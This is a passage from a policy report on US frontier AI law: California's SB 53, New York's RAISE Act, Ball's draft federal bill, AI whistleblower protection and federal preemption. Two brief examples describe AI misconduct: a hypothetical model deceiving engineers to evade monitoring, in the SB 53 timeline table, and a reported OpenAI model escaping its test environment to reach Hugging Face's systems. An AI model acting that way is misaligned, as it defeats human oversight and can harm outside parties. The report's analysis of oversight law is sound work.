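The definition leaves out risks from information that is already public in similar form and from lawful federal activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before release. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), responses to incidents, and risks from the developer's own use of its models.

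The law doesn't say how good any of these practices must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), states that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that promises three months of testing by outside experts breaks the law if it stops after two months, while a rival that promised only two weeks does not. The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise less, and public criticism is the main pressure on them to promise more.

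### One model from training to an incident

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. This example illustrates when each duty applies.

| Date | Event | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Training begins | Have a published framework and follow it |
| 1 April | Staff start using the model to write software | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
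| 1 July | The developer releases the model | Publish a transparency report by that day |
| 1 August | The developer drops a promised test from its framework | Publish the new framework and a justification by 31 August |
| 1 October | Engineers discover that the model has been deceiving them to evade monitoring, outside any test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 October |
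| 5 October | Engineers discover that the incident puts lives in imminent danger | Tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours |

The developer doesn't need permission at any stage. Its transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a way to contact the company. A large developer like this one must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the longer document that many developers already publish with a new model.

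The public sees the framework and the transparency report, with redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summaries on internal use and the incident report are exempt from California's public records law, so the public doesn't see them. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish combined, anonymized information about incidents each year. Officials may therefore learn about the model between January and July, the stage that worried Ball and Kokotajlo most, while outsiders learn almost nothing.

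If the developer misses a deadline, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.05 percent of this company's annual revenue. A false statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

A developer with the same model but only $400 million in revenue wouldn't have to have a framework or send summaries on internal use. It would still have to publish the basic release information and report incidents. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the Attorney General couldn't fine it for failing to do either.

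SB 53 would do little to help the delivery driver injured by an AI agent in a warehouse. The developer's framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, so it might not mention how the company tests warehouse agents. The developer would have to report the injury only if it came from a loss of control of the model, which may not include a mistake by the agent.

The published documents could matter more in lawsuits over larger harms. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the documents could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. But in the trial Ball imagined, a developer's candid risk plan helped the plaintiff prove the harm was foreseeable. SB 53 requires such a plan and provides no liability shield, so company lawyers have good reason to keep it vague.

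The computing threshold may also miss dangerous models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek would fall below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. More efficient training methods let developers build more capable models with less computing power. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

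### What legislators removed

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2030. According to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, then sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General within 30 days. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the late start would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

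Legislators dropped the audits in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. Transformer reported that catching a company in a violation would then depend "almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". SB 53 protects employees who speak up, but only if their work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the other concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential, which an earlier version would have made public.

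They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. Under the final text, the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report it. But they broadened the law in one respect, by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to 50 in the final law.

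Transformer reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a narrower provision that lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's incident reporting.

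The bill that remained would mostly require a handful of companies to publish documents that many of them already shared, though inconsistently. The main change is that a company must now follow its safety policy, which it could once ignore, until it publicly revises it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the act closely tracks SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gizmodo's *New York State Just Put Itself on a Legal Collision Course* reported that it also uses the $500 million revenue threshold.

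The newsletter Roko's Basilisk identified three differences between New York's rules and California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, so the hypothetical developer that made its discovery on 1 October would have until 4 October instead of 16 October. New York also raises fines for repeat offenders. Finally, it is creating a dedicated office that can write rules, while California relies on existing agencies. That office could take New York beyond disclosure by using its power to specify what developers must do.

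### Ball's draft federal law

Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Ball published a bill for Congress that would require similar disclosures nationwide and pause some state rules. The text, Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, differs from SB 53 in several ways:

| | SB 53 | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations that have more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months |
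| Who must publish a model spec | Nobody | Developers of language models made for children, and developers with at least 25 million monthly US users whose products minors may use |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | More than 100 |
| Theft of unreleased model weights | An incident only if someone is hurt or killed | Always an incident |
| Incident reporting | Deadlines in the law | Commitments in the developer's own framework |
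| Enforcement | California's Attorney General | The Federal Trade Commission |

Ball measures spending in order to cover companies like Safe Superintelligence, a startup that spends heavily on research but plans to release no product until it has built a superintelligence. Under SB 53, a company with so little revenue would need no safety framework, and it would publish its first transparency report only when it released the superintelligence. Ball's draft would require it to publish a framework years earlier because of its spending. It wouldn't need a model spec, because it has no public users. A company with a popular companion chatbot, such as Character.AI, might need a model spec but not a safety framework.

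The draft revives two of the 2024 proposals that SB 53 left out. One is the model spec, which would have an annex on how the developer protects children. The other is notice of new capabilities, in a weaker form. The draft counts the first time a model reaches a dangerous capability as a critical safety incident, but the developer would set out in its own framework whom it tells and when.

The draft would also require developers to include more in their frameworks than California's SB 53 does. A developer would have to state the conditions under which it would stop training or withhold a model, name the people responsible, and say how far outsiders could reproduce its tests. But like SB 53, the draft lets the developer set the thresholds.

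In return for these duties, states would lose for three years the power to adopt or enforce new obligations on how developers build, train, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure. They could still regulate the people who use AI, such as therapists or schools, and apply general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy. The federal disclosure duties would continue after the three-year pause ended.

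The pause could affect SB 53. Ball's essay describes a ban on enacting state laws, but his legislative text would also stop states from enforcing them, and its definition of disclosure mandates includes safety assessments. California's ability to keep enforcing SB 53 would depend on whether a court considered its obligations "new". Congress has since considered a similar exchange in a June 2026 House discussion draft, which pairs mandatory transparency and third-party audits with a three-year freeze on state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

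Ball's draft gives developers no safe harbor, although he had proposed one months earlier. Under the draft, courts would consider how a developer distributed its model and who controlled the model when the harm occurred, but developers would get no new defense. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that he had changed his mind about the common law. He now thought ordinary liability would probably work well for the next few years, though it might need profound changes later.

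### How AGI-aware conservatives received SB 53

Ball supported SB 53 without much enthusiasm. In September 2025 he told Transformer there was about a 75 percent chance that Newsom would sign it that month. He doubted it would calm public fears about AI, saying the average American wouldn't trust AI companies more after reading "mandatory disclosures about how they mitigate biorisk". He added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

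By February 2026 he was more worried about what the law lacked. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* considered two criticisms of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The first was that they set no substantive safety requirements. He agreed, but thought this was partly a strength because nobody knew the best safeguards. He took more seriously the second criticism, that nobody checks whether developers follow their own frameworks. He compared this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts but not to have them audited, leaving investors unable to tell whether the numbers were true.

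An early dispute over whether OpenAI had broken SB 53 strengthened Ball's concern. He declined to say who was right because he was advising an organization drafting a report on the law's implementation. He thought people would keep arguing about such cases online until some trusted body could settle them.

Ball still thought legislators had probably been right to remove the audit clauses from both bills. Those clauses left open who would do the audits, what qualifications auditors would need and who would oversee them. But he suspected independent verification would be ready within a year or two. He wanted private bodies, preferably under federal oversight, to check developers' safety claims and report what they found. He disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance startup, a business that could gain from such checks.

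His view of state laws shifted too. In June 2026, less than a year after proposing a pause on state disclosure mandates, he praised the states as laboratories for policy, according to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He pointed to the similar transparency provisions in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He still objected to other state laws, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

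Hammond appears to have taken no public position on SB 53, although he signed the letter supporting SB 813. The Foundation for American Innovation also published Ball's federal proposal on its website as *Be It Enacted*, but publishing a fellow's commentary isn't an institutional endorsement of California's law. Elsewhere on the right, the libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* called SB 53 a better first step than SB 1047. It added that the law's value would depend on how well the state carried it out and whether it kept the definition of "frontier" up to date.

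## The case for protecting AI whistleblowers

When California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53, they left its enforcement largely to employees willing to report their own company. Those employees risk their jobs and savings. American law gives them little protection because it mostly covers people who report illegal acts, and a dangerous decision about an AI model may be legal.

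### The gap in the law

No single federal law protects all whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, who can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if no one has broken a law. Workers at private companies rely on statutes about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as shareholder fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's goes further, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

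They cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it's unclear whether any law would have protected them from retaliation.

Contracts can also keep employees quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later proposed disclosure rules with Ball, left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him little help.

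In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not solve this problem because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

Whistleblowers also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's agreements required workers to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The whistleblowers could complain to the SEC because one of its rules forbids companies to obstruct reports to the commission, but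 no comparable federal rule covered warnings about dangerous models.

### What Grassley's bill would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who in 1986 helped strengthen the federal law against defrauding the government, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, including hospitals and retailers that use AI as well as frontier developers.

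A worker would have to reasonably believe that a report concerned one of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The clause on dangers fills the gap the open letter described. The clause on security would protect an engineer who reports that a model's weights are poorly secured, even if no one has stolen them.

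The worker could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. Reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, would also count, but reports to journalists or the public would not.

The bill lets a worker complain to the Secretary of Labor if an employer fires, demotes, blacklists or otherwise punishes them for such a report. Its procedure comes from a law that protects aviation workers. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. If the Labor Department doesn't decide within 180 days, the worker can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

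A worker who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't use an arbitration agreement to keep the worker from filing a complaint.

The bill would have solved only part of Kokotajlo's problem. He could have signed OpenAI's agreement and still reported a danger to Congress. But he wanted to be free to warn the public, and the bill wouldn't clearly have stopped OpenAI from making him choose between that freedom and his equity.

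In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from two nonprofits, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill and propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They concede that letting employees go straight to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. They would also prohibit agreements that appear to forbid protected reports, because an employee may stay silent without learning that the agreement is unenforceable.

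The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators. A researcher at a testing group such as METR works for that group, not the developer, and so may have no protection if the developer retaliates. Inspectors at Ball's private regulators would have the same problem. Gitau and colleagues cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal law on reports of shareholder fraud, as a warning. In 2010, Grassley and another senator complained that narrow readings of that law had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress had to amend the law.

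### How SB 53 compares

California's SB 53 protects far fewer people, but it requires large developers to set up an internal channel for reporting problems. The table compares Grassley's bill with the final text of SB 53.

| | Grassley's bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors, current and former, of almost any business | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
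| Protected subjects | Breaches of federal law involving AI, poor responses to substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of SB 53 |
| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Required at large developers, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Notice of rights | Not required | Required |
| Restrictive contracts | Can't waive the worker's rights | Developers may not adopt contracts or policies that prevent protected reports |
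| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Court orders, including temporary ones during the case, and legal fees |

SB 53's biggest weakness is its limit on who qualifies for protection. A software engineer or an accountant may notice a problem but not qualify, because they have no responsibility for managing catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), a reporter at the San Francisco Public Press, argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

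SB 53 lets a court order temporary relief while the case continues, which matters to someone who has just lost a job. In this respect it is stronger than Grassley's bill, which has no express provision for relief before the worker wins.

### An engineer and a skipped test

The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff warned that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases (summarized in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A simpler, invented case shows how the two laws would treat such a warning.

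An engineer at a large frontier developer learns that her company has released a model without testing whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. An earlier version had given alarming answers. No law required the test, and the company's published safety framework doesn't mention it. She tells her manager and then a senator's office, and the company fires her three weeks later.

Under Grassley's bill, her job title wouldn't matter, and both reports would go to people on the bill's list. She would have to show that she reasonably believed there was a specific danger and that the company had failed to respond appropriately. The earlier version's answers help her because, without them, she might have evidence only that the company had skipped a procedure.

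The company could answer that running a shorter test was an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues therefore want to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that no comparable federal law makes a whistleblower prove both a danger and an inadequate response to it, and that an employer could use even a cosmetic response as a defense.

She would also have to act quickly. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the aviation law whose procedure the bill uses gives workers only 90 days to do so.

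The amount she recovered would depend heavily on whether a court counted her equity as lost pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. If she earned that much and spent a year out of work, double back pay would be about $1.1 million with equity, or about $560,000 without it. Courts haven't settled whether unvested shares count as lost pay, so supporters want the bill to state that they do.

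SB 53 would protect her only if her job involved managing the risk of critical safety incidents. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A virus could meet that definition. A skipped test of agents that run warehouse machinery probably wouldn't, even if it led to injuries like the delivery driver's. SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General or "a federal authority", and a court might have to decide whether a senator's office is one.

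If the company had promised the virus test in its framework, skipping it would have broken SB 53. The engineer could then report a violation without proving any danger. California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected breaches of state law, could help her even if she didn't work on safety. The clause on legal violations in Grassley's bill wouldn't cover the broken promise, because it applies only to federal law.

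### What Congress has done with the bill

Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee and was still there in June 2026, with six cosponsors, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. In mid-September, a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups still listed whistleblower protection among measures that deserved Congress's attention.

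*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which House Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released together, also copies most of the text on complaints, remedies and waivers from Grassley's bill. But it defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law only, and it drops the clause on security lapses. The engineer who has no broken rule to report would seem to lose her protection.

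A cross-reference in the draft might still protect her. It covers disclosures described in a section of civil service law, including those about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If courts applied that section to private companies, she wouldn't have to prove that her employer's response was inadequate. The sponsors would do better to state this protection explicitly, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Obernolte's office mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law.

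The draft would make only some of the leading state protections national, although Trahan's office, in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), described it as raising them to a national standard. California and Illinois go further by requiring notice of rights and an anonymous internal channel, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI development, and courts would have to decide whether those include SB 53's whistleblower rules.

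In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The online commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called the whistleblower section the best-thought-out provision of the earlier draft and criticized the new bill for leaving it out.

By December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, including Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would let the government block dangerous models. Unfinished bills lapse in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Grassley will have to reintroduce his whistleblower protections unless they become law through the defense bill first.

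### Support on the right

Two other Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats joined Grassley as original sponsors. Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. Grassley argued that too many people in AI feel unable to speak up and that whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with the industry, according to a release from Senator Coons's office (2025). He is concerned partly about Congress's own access to information, since restrictive agreements can discourage employees from talking to lawmakers.

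Ball stated his position most clearly in a 2024 proposal with Kokotajlo, which called for whistleblower protection modeled on the last version of SB 1047. He also supported SB 53, which contains weaker whistleblower protection. Hammond and the Foundation for American Innovation appear to have taken no public position on Grassley's bill. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), which pairs disclosure rules for frontier models with whistleblower protection.

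Whistleblower protection suits people who distrust regulators because it creates no agency and requires no license, audit or test. The Labor Department and the courts already handle retaliation claims, and a company that doesn't punish its critics has little new to do. The protection is also useful whether or not AGI arrives soon. Officials may hear of real dangers earlier, and employees will have little to report if there are none. Gitau and colleagues similarly present public disclosure as an alternative to burdensome rules on risk management.

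But the bill could still lead courts to set safety standards. To decide whether a company responded "appropriately" to a danger, a judge or jury would have to consider what a good response would be. Ball objected to negligence law because it puts such questions to people who can't answer them. Deleting that language would therefore help whistleblowers and address a concern of the bill's more skeptical conservative readers.

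No prominent conservative appears to have publicly argued against whistleblower protection itself. Resistance has mostly been inaction. The bill stayed in the committee chaired by Republican Bill Cassidy even after 22 groups wrote to him in support, as Senator Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The White House has generally preferred voluntary industry commitments to new laws, according to Lau and colleagues, which leaves little room for a new right to sue AI companies.

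### Trade secrets, national security and weak claims

Companies may fear that employees will leak trade secrets. Grassley's bill limits this risk by protecting only lawful acts and only reports to officials or to people inside the company. An engineer who posted model weights online would get no protection.

The word "lawful" could also cause trouble for honest whistleblowers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they confidentially reveal a trade secret to the government to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly cover reports about a danger that breaks no law, so a company might argue that the engineer had unlawfully disclosed its test results. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to every report the new law protects.

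Congress has national security reasons both to protect reports and to control where they go. An employee may be the first to notice that a foreign government could steal a model, and the bill's clause on security lapses encourages that employee to speak up. But the bill allows reports to any member of Congress and sets up no special channel for classified information. It doesn't legalize illegal leaks, and even the broader right to public disclosure that Gitau and colleagues propose would exclude classified material. A secure channel to the intelligence committees would give employees a safer way to report sensitive information.

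Employers also worry that workers will invent safety concerns to avoid dismissal for poor performance. The bill requires a reasonable belief, and an employer with good records can prove that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. The aviation procedure also allows the Labor Department to order a worker who files a frivolous complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. That amount is a small deterrent, but an engineer who publicly accuses a leading AI company can lose far more in future earnings.

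Whistleblowers are hard to protect because outsiders often can't tell why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues would have courts presume retaliation when a company punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the company shows otherwise. They would also allow fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. These changes would make retaliation riskier, but they would also give a worker who expects dismissal more reason to file a weak report first.

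## The case for existing law and a single federal rule

Supporters of private certification, disclosure laws and whistleblower protection assume that existing law leaves gaps. Critics who favor deregulation think the gaps are small and that new state rules will do more damage than the gaps they fill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument to a House subcommittee in September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he asked Congress to override state regulation of frontier models and to consider a few light federal rules in its place.

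### What existing law already reaches

Thierer distinguishes developing AI from using it. States already have laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security, and can enforce them against anyone who does harm with AI. He quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that these laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". He objects to rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as mandatory audits, because they treat developers as "guilty until proven innocent". He argues that America should try things before regulating them, as it did with the internet in the 1990s, rather than regulate first as Europe does.

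The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, made a similar point about SB 813. It told legislators that courts were "already well-equipped" to judge whether a company had acted reasonably, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). If a private regulator wrote good standards, a developer could cite them at trial without a new statute. Both the lawyers and Thierer think courts can handle much of what Ball wanted to take away from them, though the lawyers wanted developers to stay fully liable and Thierer is open to "tailored liability rules".

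The example of the injured delivery driver supports their argument, because he can already sue for negligence and the first version of SB 813 could have defeated his claim.

Existing law is much weaker against a catastrophe. If a model helped someone release a virus that killed thousands of people, the damages could exceed everything the developer owned, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter the developer too little. Victims also can't claim damages until the harm has happened, and an engineer who foresaw the harm might have no legal protection for reporting the danger.

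Thierer wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, rather than leaving those risks entirely to the courts. He says Congress can give them more authority and money. He would keep states out because their officials lack the necessary technical expertise and classified intelligence, and because their rules affect people far beyond their borders.

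### Fifty rulebooks, or California's

A company that sells software nationwide may have to follow many state AI laws, which can define "high risk" or even "artificial intelligence" differently. Thierer argues that this hurts small companies most, and quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". If compliance cost every company a hypothetical $200,000 a year, a startup earning $2 million would spend 10 percent of its revenue on it, while a company earning $5 billion would spend 0.004 percent.

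The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mostly on how much state laws slow adoption, for which he used CCIA's own assumptions. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, so many of the more than 1,000 pending bills Thierer warned about would never become law.

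The argument about small companies is stronger against some laws than others. Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and the state's governor, Jared Polis, complained of a "complex compliance regime". SB 53 spares most startups because its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

An analyst for Chamber of Progress, another tech trade group, criticized SB 53 on different grounds, writing that it "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. That description is fair, because a developer can break the law without hurting anyone. The law's supporters intend this because they don't want to wait for a catastrophe.

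Critics also worry that California will end up regulating the whole country. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* observes that the state's approach often becomes the national standard because of its size. Thierer adds that states can't serve as laboratories if one or two of them set the rules for everyone. This complaint is in tension with the one about a patchwork, because companies have a single rulebook if every developer follows California's rules. The problem then is that people in the other 49 states didn't vote for the legislators who wrote it. The rules for frontier models do seem to be converging, since New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53.

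Auditing rules could still diverge. The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The group warned that California was building its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### How a voluntary certificate becomes compulsory

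The libertarian Reason Foundation gave an early version of SB 813 a qualified welcome. Its *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for rewarding voluntary cooperation and giving developers predictability without heavy-handed regulation. It described the liability protection as "limited", but Senate Judiciary staff read the bill as granting near-total immunity, except for intentional misconduct.

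The foundation's main worry was that a voluntary body can acquire coercive power. FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms, grew out of voluntary associations that the federal government gradually gave formal powers to make and enforce rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA over expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight. The foundation warned that California's private regulators could follow the same path if legislators didn't set clear limits.

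Certification can become compulsory in practice even if legislators do nothing. Suppose the startup with $2 million in revenue sells a scheduling agent to hospitals. Its larger rivals get certified, so a hospital's purchasing office starts asking for a certificate, and the startup's insurer charges more without one. The startup can legally refuse, but it will lose customers. Ball expects large corporate customers to prefer certified suppliers and counts this as a benefit. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) already advises organizations that rely on AI to follow SB 813 and AB 1405 closely, because outside assessments may become a more important part of compliance.

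Believers in free markets have little reason to object when customers want evidence that a product is safe. They have a stronger objection if the government limits who can issue certificates, because a startup then can't look elsewhere for cheaper evidence, or if courts begin to treat uncertified companies as negligent.

Early standards may favor incumbents too, since their writers will probably start from what the leading companies already do. But the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, both trade associations, opposed SB 813 in 2025 partly because they thought it gave industry too small a role in the private regulators. TechNet preferred established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. If large companies can spare more engineers for such bodies than startups can, TechNet's alternative might favor incumbents more than the bill did.

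A White House agreement illustrates both worries. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, work with an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. If Congress did that, smaller developers could be bound by terms that the industry's largest companies had accepted for themselves.

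### Where they part from AGI-aware conservatives

Thierer compares AI with the internet, while Ball expects systems that can do all human cognitive labor. If AI develops as the internet did, the first serious harms will probably be small enough for courts and legislators to learn from, so it makes sense to try first and regulate later. If such systems arrive soon, the first serious harm might be a catastrophe. Ball supports disclosure partly to give officials some warning.

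But someone who expects AGI soon won't necessarily agree with Ball. Thierer also argues that the United States is in an "AI Cold War" with China and that conflicting state rules would hold the country back. This argument might be more persuasive to someone who thinks AGI is only a few years away, because a short delay could then decide which country builds it first.

Ball and Thierer also disagree about what government can do. Ball expects a central regulator to be slow and open to capture, so he proposed private regulators. Thierer would give frontier safety to a federal technical office, which suggests he trusts federal officials more than Ball does. In 2025 Ball proposed pausing some state laws, but he has since moved away from Thierer on that issue too.

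### Federal attempts to displace state law

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz worked out a compromise version, and Thierer endorsed it on 30 June. The next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They tried to add it to the annual defense bill and failed again. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise promised to "look for other places" for it, The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported.

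Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can only ask courts to strike those laws down. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

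The order also did not stop states from legislating. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. Thierer had quoted three Democratic governors who worried about a patchwork, and all three later signed AI laws. Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that same December. Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in Connecticut, although CCIA had asked him on 7 May 2026 to veto it. A week after that request, Polis signed a lighter replacement for Colorado's AI Act.

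The federal government has come closest to success in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the state's original law, and legislators replaced it before any court ruled. But Governor Polis had criticized that law, and legislators had delayed it, before Trump issued his order.

The administration kept pushing for a single federal rule in 2026. On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the commission had no power to preempt state law. By late November, Congress still hadn't passed a preemption statute.

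### Disclosure in return for preemption

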